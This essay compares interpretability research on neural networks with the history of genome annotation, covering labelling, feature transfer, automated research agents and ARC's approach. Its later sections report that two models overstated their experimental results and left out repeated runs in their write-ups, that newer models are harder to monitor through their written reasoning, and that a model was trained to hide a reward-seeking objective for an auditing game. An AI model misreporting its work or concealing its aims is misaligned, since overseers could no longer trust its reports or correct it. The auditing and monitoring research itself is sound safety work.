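Critics object that the money could have funded other research. At $250,000 a year, a common size for a grant to a single laboratory, $288 million would support about 230 laboratories for five years. Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2012 that projects like ENCODE draw money and talent away from researchers who pursue their own questions. The work on BCL11A somewhat supports him, because small groups that asked specific questions found the gene's role and its enhancer.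 But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the consortia, because their data save other laboratories from repeating the same measurements, and nobody has added up those savings.

Catalogues also leave most of the explaining to later research. ENCODE notes that more than 80% of the variants identified by genome-wide association studies lie outside coding DNA, and that how they contribute to disease is unknown. Finding such a variant inside a registry element makes a regulatory effect more plausible and suggests which cells to study, but it does not identify the affected gene.

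The weakness that received the least attention in 2012 was dependence on renewed funding. A finished sequence stays useful, but a database needs staff to add new papers and correct old entries. In May 2025 the US government cancelled many research grants to Harvard University, including one that supported FlyBase, the fruit-fly database that helped to found the Gene Ontology. FlyBase laid off staff and asked the laboratories that use it for donations. A federal judge ruled in September that the cancellations were unlawful. The administration had also proposed cutting the 2026 budget of the National Institutes of Health, NHGRI's parent agency, by about 40%. Congress rejected the cut and kept the budget roughly level, but that doesn't guarantee funding for any particular database. The original five-year plans for IGVF and MorPhiC end in about 2026 and 2027.

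### Who labels neurons and features?

Language models write most of the labels for neural networks. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) described an early large effort in which GPT-4 wrote and scored an explanation for every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2. OpenAI called the explanations imperfect.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce extended this approach, labelling all 458,752 neurons in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each neuron, their system wrote several descriptions based on the chats and web pages that activated it most strongly, then kept the one that scored best in simulation, where a model predicts the neuron's activations from the description. One neuron apparently responded to spelling rather than to the idea of stability, since the description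 "mentions of stability, reliability" scored only 0.08, whereas a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

The final labels scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for labels that people wrote for a sample of the neurons. The system had chosen its labels using the same kind of score, so its higher average does not show that it describes neurons better than people do. It also used only the strongest activations, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that weaker ones sometimes matter to the behaviour being studied.

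Google DeepMind releases interpretability tools for its Gemma models and leaves much of the labelling to others. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models because the cost of training a full set was keeping researchers outside industry from using them. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) describes the successor, which covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which approximate what a layer computes instead of only re-expressing its activations. Other researchers may reuse all of it freely.

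Neuronpedia is the closest thing the field has to a shared database. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, founded it, and it now hosts work from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and academic groups. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other patterns. Its *Introduction* lists 8.6 million neurons in ten models, with explanations from community researchers. A November 2026 post in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* reports 1.3 million community explanations, enough to cover at most about 15% of those neurons.

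Coverage of autoencoder features can be much higher. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used 131,072 features, and Neuronpedia had automatic explanations for 129,642 of them, or 99%. The study compared terms, formulas and programs by the features they activate. Features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text accounted for 56–91% of the similarity between items unless the researchers gave more weight to rare features. The 99% figure counts every feature equally, so it is weak evidence of how many of the informative features have good labels.

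Goodfire's atlas of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses the most ambitious method. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on a neuron before describing it, instead of only reading the text that activated it.

| Resource | Parts covered | Who writes the labels | How they are checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Every neuron in GPT-2 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 scores them |
| Choi and colleagues | 458,752 neurons in one Llama model | A specially trained model | Another model predicts activations from the label |
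| Neuronpedia | 8.6 million neurons, plus features of many models | Language models and volunteers | Some have scores, others have none |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neurons in one Qwen model | AI agents that run experiments | Prediction, simulation and newly written text |

Neuronpedia's records include a rough equivalent of an evidence code. One feature of a Llama model has the label "phrases related to product descriptions and company announcements", and Neuronpedia shows that a bot requested the label, that GPT-4o-mini wrote it, and which prompting method was used. A feature of a small Pythia model has a label about notable people in the arts, also written by GPT-4o-mini, and Neuronpedia marks that label "No Scores". A geneticist would recognize this as IEA, the code for annotations that no curator has checked. Most users would also benefit from knowing whether anyone has ablated the feature,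 as an IMP code would show for a gene.

People could check more of the labels, but such evaluations are often noisy and expensive, as *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) warns. The paper proposes a cheaper and more accurate procedure. Even accurate ratings would test only whether a description fits the inputs.

### What happens when the model is replaced

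The main objection to building an ENCODE for neural networks is that the work would soon be out of date. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, and its interpretability team published Gemma Scope 2 that December. Gemma 4 again needed new autoencoders, and Neuronpedia now hosts its features. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), by the site's founder, gives the frequency of new models as one reason interpretability remains unsolved.

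Tools disappear as well. In February 2026, Goodfire retired its interface for exploring the features of Llama 3, according to a notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Neuronpedia depends on grants and donations, some from Anthropic, so it shares FlyBase's weakness and has a shorter history of support.

Automation answers part of this objection well. At the $0.046 per neuron that Choi and colleagues report, labelling their whole Llama model cost about $21,000. ENCODE had spent more than 13,000 times as much by 2012. Neuronpedia can also replace old labels when better methods arrive, while genomics has never been able to redo so much annotation so cheaply. In November 2025, Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced a refresh of the site's automatic labels for Gemma Scope.

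However, the labels that automation produces cheaply mostly describe inputs, and labels of this kind can also succeed on a random network. Experiments by agents cost more, and tracing whole circuits costs more still. Losing years of work on mechanisms would matter far more than throwing away $21,000 worth of labels.

The features of a network are also less stable than positions in a genome. Every biologist can refer to the same position on chromosome 2, and researchers can likewise refer to the same neuron in a given model. But the model's features depend on the autoencoder used to find them, and two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can find mostly different features. A catalogue of features therefore becomes partly obsolete when somebody trains a better autoencoder, even if the model hasn't changed.

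### Do labels transfer between models?

If the same parts recur in different models, researchers can reuse labels instead of starting again with each model. Genes recur across species because species share ancestors. Similarly, a developer makes a fine-tuned model by training an existing model further, so labels from the existing model ought to transfer well. Models from different companies have no common ancestor, so they can resemble each other only because they learned from similar text, much as birds and bats evolved wings separately.

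Fine-tuning seems to leave most labels usable. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that a model's activations stayed closely aligned with the original model's even after substantial fine-tuning, and used Neuronpedia's existing labels to describe what had changed. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that only a small subset of features shifted much when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning, and that this subset was tied to particular abilities of the model. For safety, the few labels that no longer hold may matter most, because people check an updated model to find out what the update did.

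Transfer between sizes of the same model is harder. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned a simple translation between the activations of a small model, A, and a larger one, B:

activations in B ≈ (activations in A) × P + b

P is a table of weights and b is a constant offset. With a similar translation in the other direction, an autoencoder trained on the small model can run on the large one. An autoencoder transferred from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to one with 9 billion left 21–42% of the variation in activations unexplained, partly because the small model has fewer dimensions, so its autoencoder cannot represent everything in the larger one. Further training repaired this, and in experiments on Pythia models, starting from the transferred version took 30–50% less computing than training from scratch.

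Chen and colleagues also transferred steering vectors, which are patterns added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. These vectors were meant to change the language in which the model replied, and they worked well for some languages and badly for others. An average success rate would have hidden this difference, just as the average accuracy of copied gene annotations is a poor guide to their accuracy for a particular enzyme family.

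Several groups have tried to build one set of features for unrelated models. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) translates a new model's activations into an existing, labelled set of features. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained one autoencoder on a shared space for four model families, Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3. For each of 590 candidate features, the paper compared the texts that activated it most strongly in different models. The median overlap, the number of texts in both lists divided by the number in either, was 0.569. Two lists of 50 texts with that overlap would share about 36.

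The most detailed evidence comes from Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, who trained a shared autoencoder on four models with about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. It works in four steps:

1. Each model reads the same passage, and software matches up the points where the models have read the same text.
2. Each model has its own encoder, which converts its activations into strengths for one common list of features.
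3. In half of the training steps the models choose together which features are active, and in the other half a single model chooses for all of them.
4. Each model's decoder has to reconstruct that model's activations from its own feature strengths and also from those of the other models.

The shared autoencoder explained 96.6% as much of the variation in activations as separate autoencoders did. Ognev and colleagues tested the labels with a clarity score, which reflects how well a description identifies its feature. Labels that reached 0.9 out of 1 in at least one model averaged 0.85 across all four. A label that clearly describes a feature in Llama should therefore probably describe it well in Qwen too.

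Few labels were that clear to begin with. When each shared feature had a single label, only 10.6% of the pairings of a label with a model reached 0.9. For separate autoencoders, the figure was between 4.1% and 10.2%. The 99% coverage on Neuronpedia shows that almost every feature can have some label, but perhaps only one in ten has a clear one by a strict standard. The two results come from different features and models, though.

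Causal roles transferred least well between models. Across pairs of models, a feature's clarity scores had a correlation of 0.93, so a feature with a clear label in one model usually had one in another. The correlation was only 0.37 for faithfulness, which concerns a feature's effect on behaviour, and 0.48 in a separate test of features' effects on the output. The same feature may fire on the same text in two models but affect their outputs differently, so a causal finding from one model needs to be tested again in another, just as a finding about the mouse enhancer of BCL11A would need to be tested in humans.

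Researchers can add new models to the common list without changing the existing features or labels. Ognev and colleagues trained only an encoder, a decoder and offsets for each new model, and the reconstructions were about as good as those from an autoencoder built specifically for that model. The added models included Qwen3.5-2B, which has a partly different architecture, and Hunyuan-1.8B, from a company whose models were not used in the original training. A simpler translation in the style of *Atlas-Alignment* reached only about two-thirds of the specialized autoencoder's performance on the two models where they tried it.

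However, good reconstruction does not prove that thousands of old labels are right for a new model. The direct check of what features meant in the new models covered six features, which Ognev and colleagues had selected because they worked in all the original models. All the models were small, and the training text was in English. It is unknown whether labels would transfer to a model hundreds of times larger, with abilities that the small ones lack.

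A shared atlas would therefore be a good source of first guesses, if it recorded how each label was obtained. It would also make mistakes easy to spread, since a wrong label would be copied to every model in the atlas. Genomic databases kept copied labels without testing them because nobody could repeat an experiment in a thousand species, but anyone with a model's weights can rerun the test behind a copied label and keep the label only if it passes.

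## Should interpretability move faster than genomics did?

The best reason to expect interpretability to move faster than genomics did is that researchers can repeat a test in seconds. Basic labelling has already moved faster, since programs have labelled every neuron in several models. But slow experiments were only one cause of the delay in genomics. Some of the other causes also apply to neural networks, and interpretability researchers face additional difficulties that geneticists rarely did.

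### Which causes of delay disappear?

Researchers can read every value in a network, so they never have to wait for someone to measure a rare tissue. They can switch off one neuron and leave its neighbours alone, while a common CRISPR method silences a long stretch of DNA at once. Repeated runs barely differ, so two are enough to measure even a tiny effect on a given prompt, whereas geneticists need very large groups of people to detect small effects.

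In *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, Goodfire's chief technology officer Dan Balsam gives an example of what this precision allows. Language models consistently gave the bad answer that someone who has had four drinks should drive their friends home because everyone else has had eight. A Goodfire researcher traced the problem to a single neuron whose activation rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Turning the neuron up corrected the answer, with no side effects according to Balsam. By comparison, geneticists took five years to get from discovering BCL11A's role in haemoglobin to finding the enhancer that controls the gene. Balsam was promoting a product, though, and chose a case in which one neuron was responsible.

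Speed helps much less when a function depends on several neurons. The language model Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons. At one ablation a second, one computer could test them all on a single prompt in about five days, but testing every pair would take about 3,100 years. Ten thousand computers could test every pair in under four months, but testing every group of three would still take them around 46,000 years. Researchers therefore need some idea of which combinations are worth testing, just as geneticists do.

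| Cause of delay in genomics | In neural networks |
|---|---|
| Slow, expensive experiments | Almost gone |
| Tools that disturb neighbouring parts | Gone for single neurons and weights |
| Cell types that nobody has measured | Anyone can run a new prompt, but nobody can run them all |
| Small effects hidden by noise | Mostly gone, but thousands of small effects are still hard to explain |
| Roles that depend on context | Still there |
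| Parts that cover for one another | Still there |
| Attention to familiar parts | Gone for labels, which programs can write for every neuron, but not for circuits |

Interpretability experiments are easy to run, which solves the problems in genomics that came from laboratory work. This helps much less with the problems that came from how genomes are organized, because neural networks are organized in a similar way.

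### What is harder about a network

Geneticists could compare species to find DNA that selection had conserved, so they knew where to look before they knew what any of it did. Neural networks have no such record, but researchers have a partial substitute. The gradient calculation used in training estimates, for all the weights at once, how a small change to each would affect the output, and researchers can repeat it on any prompt. But it only identifies what matters on the prompts they try, whereas conservation reflects millions of years of conditions that organisms had to survive.

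Features that recur in separately trained models are another possible guide to what matters. But a hidden aim might be unique to one model, and comparing models would then miss it, much as comparing mammals misses enhancers that only primates have.

Networks also change while people study them. Labels can carry over to some extent from one model to the next, but changes within a single model would be a more basic problem. Balsam thinks that whether monitoring can ever be enough depends on whether a model's weights stay fixed after training. If future models keep learning during use, an explanation could go out of date within days, and developers would have to control the learning process instead of relying on monitoring.

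Newer models are getting harder to monitor in other ways, whereas the human genome did not become harder to study while geneticists were working on it. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As a result, more of what safety researchers want to know is inside the network, where they can find it only through interpretability.

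This is one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. Lindsey, who works on the team, writes that its main aim used to be a full understanding of how networks work. It now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model broke into a company's computers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. So two of the field's leading teams no longer work mainly towards the kind of complete account that geneticists want of the genome. This may make interpretability useful sooner, but complete understanding will probably take longer.

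Evolution also did not shape the human genome to fool geneticists. Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), points out in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that training shapes a model to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. He adds that most cryptographers believe someone could scramble any program so thoroughly that no practical analysis of its code would reveal more than its inputs and outputs do. If a model's weights were scrambled like that, reading all of them would not help. That is a worst case, and the circuits researchers have already traced show that ordinary training leaves at least some of a network readable.

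The last difference is what people want the knowledge for. A developer making a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough to use, may have to show that the system will not do certain things under any circumstances. Geneticists seldom had to show anything like this. Regulators could approve a gene therapy because it helped patients in trials and its known risks were acceptable, and doctors could monitor those patients for years afterwards. A developer has much less time to notice a rare failure in a model that millions of people use at once.

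### How much of the 24 years would remain?

A simple calculation shows how much the faster experiments could matter. Biologists took 24 years to get from the draft sequence in 2001 to a compendium that lists at least one function for 82% of protein-coding genes. Suppose that 60% of that time went on experiments, that interpretability researchers can do the experiments 20 times faster, and that everything else takes as long as before. Then

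time needed = 24 × (1 − e + e ÷ s)

where e is the share of the delay that was experimental and s is how many times faster the experiments become. With e = 0.6 and s = 20, the answer is 24 × (0.4 + 0.03), or about 10 years. The experiments shrink from 14.4 years to about 9 months, but the other 9.6 years remain.

Nobody has measured either number, so it is worth varying both:

| Experimental share of the delay | 5 times faster | 20 times faster | 100 times faster |
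|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18.2 years | 17.2 years | 16.9 years |
| 60% | 12.5 years | 10.3 years | 9.7 years |
| 90% | 6.7 years | 3.5 years | 2.6 years |

The answer depends mainly on the experimental share. If that share is 60%, making experiments 100 times faster instead of 20 times faster saves only about seven months. Raising the share from 60% to 90%, at 20 times faster, saves almost seven years. This is an example of Amdahl's law from computer engineering, which says that once one part of a job is fast, the slow part determines how long the whole job takes. Speed does matter at first, since going from no improvement to five times faster would save more than 11 years. But ablations are already far more than 20 times faster than most experiments on cells, so speeding them up further would save little time.

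People who disagree about how fast interpretability will move should therefore argue about why genomics was slow. The history of the gene BCL11A can support either side. Researchers needed CRISPR to map its enhancer, but faster experiments alone might not have revealed its role in haemoglobin any sooner, because researchers were looking at other things.

The ten-year figure should not be read as a forecast, because the calculation treats experiments and thinking as separate stages, although they overlap, and assumes that as many people work on networks as worked on genes. It also relies on a weak milestone. Researchers passed 82% long ago in some models if one automatic label per part is enough. But if every label needs experimental support, or if the goal is to explain how the parts work together, the calculation cannot start from 24 years, because biologists have not reached those milestones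 for the genome.

The calculation also assumes that nothing speeds up the other 9.6 years of work. If that work went twice as fast, the total would fall from 10.3 years to 5.5, a much bigger saving than infinitely fast experiments could provide. The most important question about automation is whether AI can speed up that work.

### Can AI agents do the thinking as well?

Much of the remaining work is deciding what to test and what the results mean. Balsam argues that interpretability suits AI agents unusually well, because it consists of forming and testing hypotheses about a system too complex for anyone to hold in their head. Goodfire sells an agent called Silico for $1,000 a month, which covers five to ten independent experiments a week. But its researchers had to write their own research taste into the agent's instructions, and Balsam says users notice that taste more than anything else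 about the agent. Goodfire still expects the customer to provide much of the judgement, like a professor supervising a hundred graduate students.

Agents can carry out the whole sequence of steps. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes hypotheses, another tests them with a library of 32 interpretability methods, a third checks the evidence, and a fourth revises the hypotheses or experiments. The timeline depends on how good their conclusions are.

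*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with ten agents. Each agent had to find the one feature, out of 131,072 in a Gemma 2 model, that best represented a concept such as Portuguese text or drug doses. It could write its own test passages and see which features they activated. The agents did well at finding features that fired on the right text. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100, compared with 98.9 for features chosen by human experts. A score of 92.9 means that the agent's features fired more strongly on a passage about the concept than on a control passage about 96% of the time.

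The agents did much worse at finding features that changed the model's behaviour. When Tan and colleagues amplified the chosen features to push the model's replies towards the concept, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8. This comparison is a little unfair, because some of the expert features came from public presets that people had already selected for steering. Still, the agents often misread their own measurements, which is a failure of judgement rather than speed. More generally capable agents tended to score higher, so newer models will probably do better.

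Even good scores can be hard to trust. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain what each component did in six circuits that people had already explained. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations matched the published ones fairly well. But a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered once did about as well, so the freedom to design experiments brought no consistent gain.

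Haklay and colleagues also found signs that Claude had memorized the published answer for at least one circuit and could guess others from superficial clues. Some published answers were also doubtful. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but in 150 ordinary passages the previous word received the most attention only 42% of the time, so an agent that correctly disagreed with the description would have been marked wrong. Haklay and colleagues propose instead checking whether components that supposedly do the same job can replace one another. This check requires no human answers but tests only part of an explanation.

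Agents may not benefit much from interpretability tools. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers found no clear gain from giving agents current tools such as activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An agent can also investigate a model by talking to it, which may be enough to find some problems but doesn't help anyone understand the mechanism.

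Broader tests of AI research show a similar gap between carrying out experiments and having good ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that the research group Epoch AI reported in October. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a new way of training a model. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent one that people had developed and neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

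Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Their transcripts show they had worked out that this would inflate the scores. Sol's write-up left out the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Two newer models had probably seen the human method in training but still fell short of it. This suggests that carrying out an idea can be a bottleneck, as well as coming up with it.

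MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes another test, in which the Princeton evaluation project CRUX had agents work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors graded the results and rejected the agents' papers.

AI agents do much better when they can check their progress against a number. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 after almost nine days, which closed 82% of the gap. The agents made their progress without any of them finding a fundamentally new method.

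Interpretability rarely has such a number, so overstated results do more harm. Suppose agents did the remaining 9.6 years of work ten times faster, but people still had to spend half the original time checking it. The work would take about 5.8 years instead of one.

These results come from models released by the autumn of 2026 and may soon be out of date. In a November 2026 METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the abilities AI needs for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Owen and Bye also stress that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. The evidence therefore supports a large speed-up in experiments now and a smaller one in judgement, though the speed-up in judgement could grow a lot within a year or two.

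Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, is less sure it will. In *Returning to ARC*, he warns that conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" optimized to look good in the short term, while people run short of attention to check it. He is nevertheless hiring someone to automate as much of ARC's technical work as possible.

### Predicting behaviour without labels

ARC's research could make the comparison with gene annotation largely irrelevant, because predicting a network's behaviour directly from its weights would not require labels that people can read.

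Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, explain why this might help with safety. Suppose a detector C gives 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. Then

chance of catastrophe = average of C(M(x)) over all likely inputs x

where M(x) is the model's output for input x. The obvious way to estimate this is sampling, which means running the model on many inputs and counting the catastrophes. But if a catastrophe happens once in a billion inputs, a million runs will almost certainly find none.

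A made-up neuron shows how calculation could be better than testing for estimating the risk of a rare failure. The neuron fires when 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 30 is positive, and firing counts as a catastrophe. The two inputs are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the neuron fires only when the sum is more than six standard deviations above its mean, which happens about once in a billion inputs. A tester would need around a billion runs to see it fire once, while anyone who knows the weights can calculate the probability on paper.

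Real networks are harder because each layer changes the shape of the distribution. After a neuron replaces its negative values with zero, its output no longer follows a bell curve. ARC's method carries the mean, the spread and finer statistics called cumulants from one layer to the next. Winer reports that for simple networks with random weights, this method reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling. ARC conjectures that some calculation of this kind can at least match sampling for any type of network, and calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

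The conjecture has little support so far from trained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists trained networks and realistic inputs as key challenges, and also leaves very deep or narrow random networks as open problems. Random weights are easier to handle because they mostly act independently, so a calculation can treat them as statistical noise. Training coordinates the weights, and a calculation that ignores this structure will be inaccurate.

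Even tiny trained networks can be hard to understand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes networks ARC has studied that learned simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, ARC has not managed to understand another with 16 neurons and 432 parameters. Hilton would consider just matching sampling on that network a major breakthrough, and ARC thinks fully understanding it would be harder still.

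This may be the best evidence about the earlier calculation. ARC's researchers can read every weight of the 432-parameter network, and running it takes almost no compute, so slow experiments aren't what is stopping them. Their standard is much stricter than a label or a rough account of a circuit, but it is closer to what a safety case would need.

ARC plans to watch a network during training and record each new piece of structure as it appears, partly because a finished network might be impossible to analyse. But Winer says that ARC does not yet have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure to find good small examples would be a huge red flag. The plan would also need developers' cooperation, since outsiders who download a finished model cannot watch its training.

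ARC has spent very little time on real inputs, such as the questions people send to a chatbot, although Winer thinks this has become a set of manageable technical problems. It has also neglected the question of what behaviour to reward. Winer would like to detect when a model produces a good-looking result for the wrong reasons, but can't yet explain how that would work, and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

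One former ARC researcher objected that a program searching for explanations would have to choose which parts of a model's behaviour to use its limited computing time on, and argued that nobody knows how. According to a later reply in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the plan has become more concrete and no longer seems to need a solution. A critic in the discussion of *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* liked ARC's ideas, but wanted it to improve the assumptions other interpretability researchers already use, rather than aim for a universal theory. ARC called this probably the best critique it had read in years.

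In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano reduces ARC's programme to two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he thinks very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, so if training can produce a skill, a similar search can explain it. He gives this second bet less than even odds. He puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

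A programme like this could produce almost nothing useful for years, then work on many networks at once if somebody solved the central problem. Its progress would be less gradual than that of gene annotation, which advanced a few percent at a time.

### A worm and a protein competition

Other fields that started with a complete or nearly complete record have progressed very differently from genomics. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with only 302 neurons. Forty years later, biologists still cannot predict the worm's behaviour from the diagram alone. They have explained some behaviours, such as how it backs away from a touch, but only by also doing experiments on living worms.

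One reason is that the diagram records which neurons connect, but not how strongly or whether one neuron excites or suppresses another. It also omits chemical signals that travel between neurons with no direct connection. A neural network's weights include the strength and sign of every connection, so interpretability researchers have a better starting point than worm biologists did. ARC's 16-neuron network suggests that even knowing all the weights may not be enough for a full explanation.

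Protein structure prediction developed in the opposite way. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and for decades biologists tried to predict the shape from the order of the molecules. Since 1994 they have compared their methods in a competition called CASP. Every two years the organizers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and score the predictions on a scale from 0 to 100.

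For the hardest proteins, the winning scores stayed at around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached almost 60 in 2018, and its successor reached 87 in 2020. Most of the problem was solved in those four years, although someone extrapolating from the record in 2016 would have expected it to last for decades.

CASP had two advantages that interpretability lacks. The organizers had an answer key, and laboratories had already worked out more than 100,000 protein structures that a model could learn from. Researchers can make any number of measurements on a network, but they have few explanations that everyone accepts as correct, as Haklay and colleagues found when they tried to grade their agent. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape but does not explain how the protein folds or what it does in a cell.

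These histories would lead to different forecasts. Someone who knew only about the worm would expect a complete record to yield little understanding even after 40 years, while someone who knew only about proteins would expect a long wait and then a sudden advance. The genome falls between the two, since researchers have labeled its parts steadily but have been slow to explain them. Three cases are too few to show how often each outcome occurs, especially when they are remembered for being striking. They suggest, though, that the type of problem matters more than the field it comes from. Interpretability problems where predictions can be scored against a hidden answer could be solved as suddenly as protein structure was, even if a full account of a large network remains as distant as a full account of the worm.

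## Which signs would show that interpretability is ahead of or behind the genomic pace?

The most useful sign would be success in blind audits, where investigators must find what is wrong with a model without being told. So far, investigators have mostly looked for faults that researchers planted. The interpretability tools tested so far have not measurably helped with behaviour that nobody planted.

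To compare the two fields over time, we can count years from the draft genome sequence of 2001 and from the neural network circuits that Olah and colleagues traced in 2020. Late 2026 then corresponds to about 2007 in genomics. At the genomic pace, researchers would have a function on record for 82% of a network's parts in 2044. The table matches dates this way where it makes sense. Its thresholds are judgements, but anyone who adopts them now cannot adjust them later to suit the results.

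| Measurement | Genome | Networks in late 2026 | Ahead | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage under a definition fixed in advance | Under two-thirds of genes had a known function in 2014, 82% in 2025 | About 11% of shared feature labels are clear by a strict test | 82% before 2044 | 82% after 2044 |
| Predicting unseen changes better than a simple baseline | Deep models failed in 2025, mixed results in 2026 | Three tools failed | Steady gains before cell models achieve them | No gains after cell models achieve them |
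| Gap between the real thing and a null control | No control in 2012, a clear gap for some DNA in 2013 | Little or no gap for feature labels in many larger models | Clear gap in large models | Still no gap |
| Time from finding a mechanism to a dependable intervention | 16 years for BCL11A (2007–2023) | Quick edits exist, but one worked only half the time | Most mechanisms lead to a reliable fix while the model is in use | Few ever do |
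| Labels that fail a recheck | 5–63% in three enzyme databases in 2009, almost 12% of genes disputed in 2025 | No regular count | Under 5% | Over 63% |
| Attention to a few familiar parts | Over a third of genes almost unstudied in 2014, still uneven in 2024 | Labels for every neuron in some models, few traced circuits | Under a third of neurons lack a causal test in 2033 | Over a third lack one |
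| Lag between release and explanation | 24 years from the draft to 82% coverage | Nine months from Gemma 3 to a full set of tools for studying it | Explained before a successor replaces it | Replaced first |
| Faults found in blind audits | No close match; at 90% accuracy, models could call the effect of 19% of variants, later 41% | 59% of audits find a planted fault, in the best result | Over 90% of natural faults, with few false alarms | Most natural faults missed |

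The two coverage figures for genes use different definitions, so they show only roughly how fast coverage grew. Interpretability researchers can avoid this problem if they choose the parts, the test and the pass mark before they start labelling, and use the same ones for later models. Revision rates are also easy to misread, because labels that never change may be accurate or may not have been checked. The genomic lag is too lenient a benchmark for the time between a model's release and its explanation, because an explanation that took 20 years would be ahead of the genomic pace, but hardly anyone would still be using the model.

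### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an "auditing game" in which a red team gave a model a hidden objective and four blue teams tried to discover it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Amodei cited the game in his essay as early evidence that interpretability could help find faults, since some of the successful teams had used it effectively.

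*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired its objective in two stages. It was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. According to the study, all reward models share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The red team then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide the reason. A blue team could easily notice that the model added chocolate to recipes, but to win, it had to find the motive behind all the habits, which was to score well with the reward model.

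People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025. An agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Repetition alone could account for much of that rise, because at least one of four independent agents would win about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), although someone would still have to recognize which one was right. The researchers also used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on other models.

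Sparse autoencoders helped agents win only if researchers had trained the autoencoders on text that included the invented study. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research newsletter, concluded that the autoencoders had largely served to search for incriminating documents. That is a serious limitation, because a real fault may not come from any particular document.

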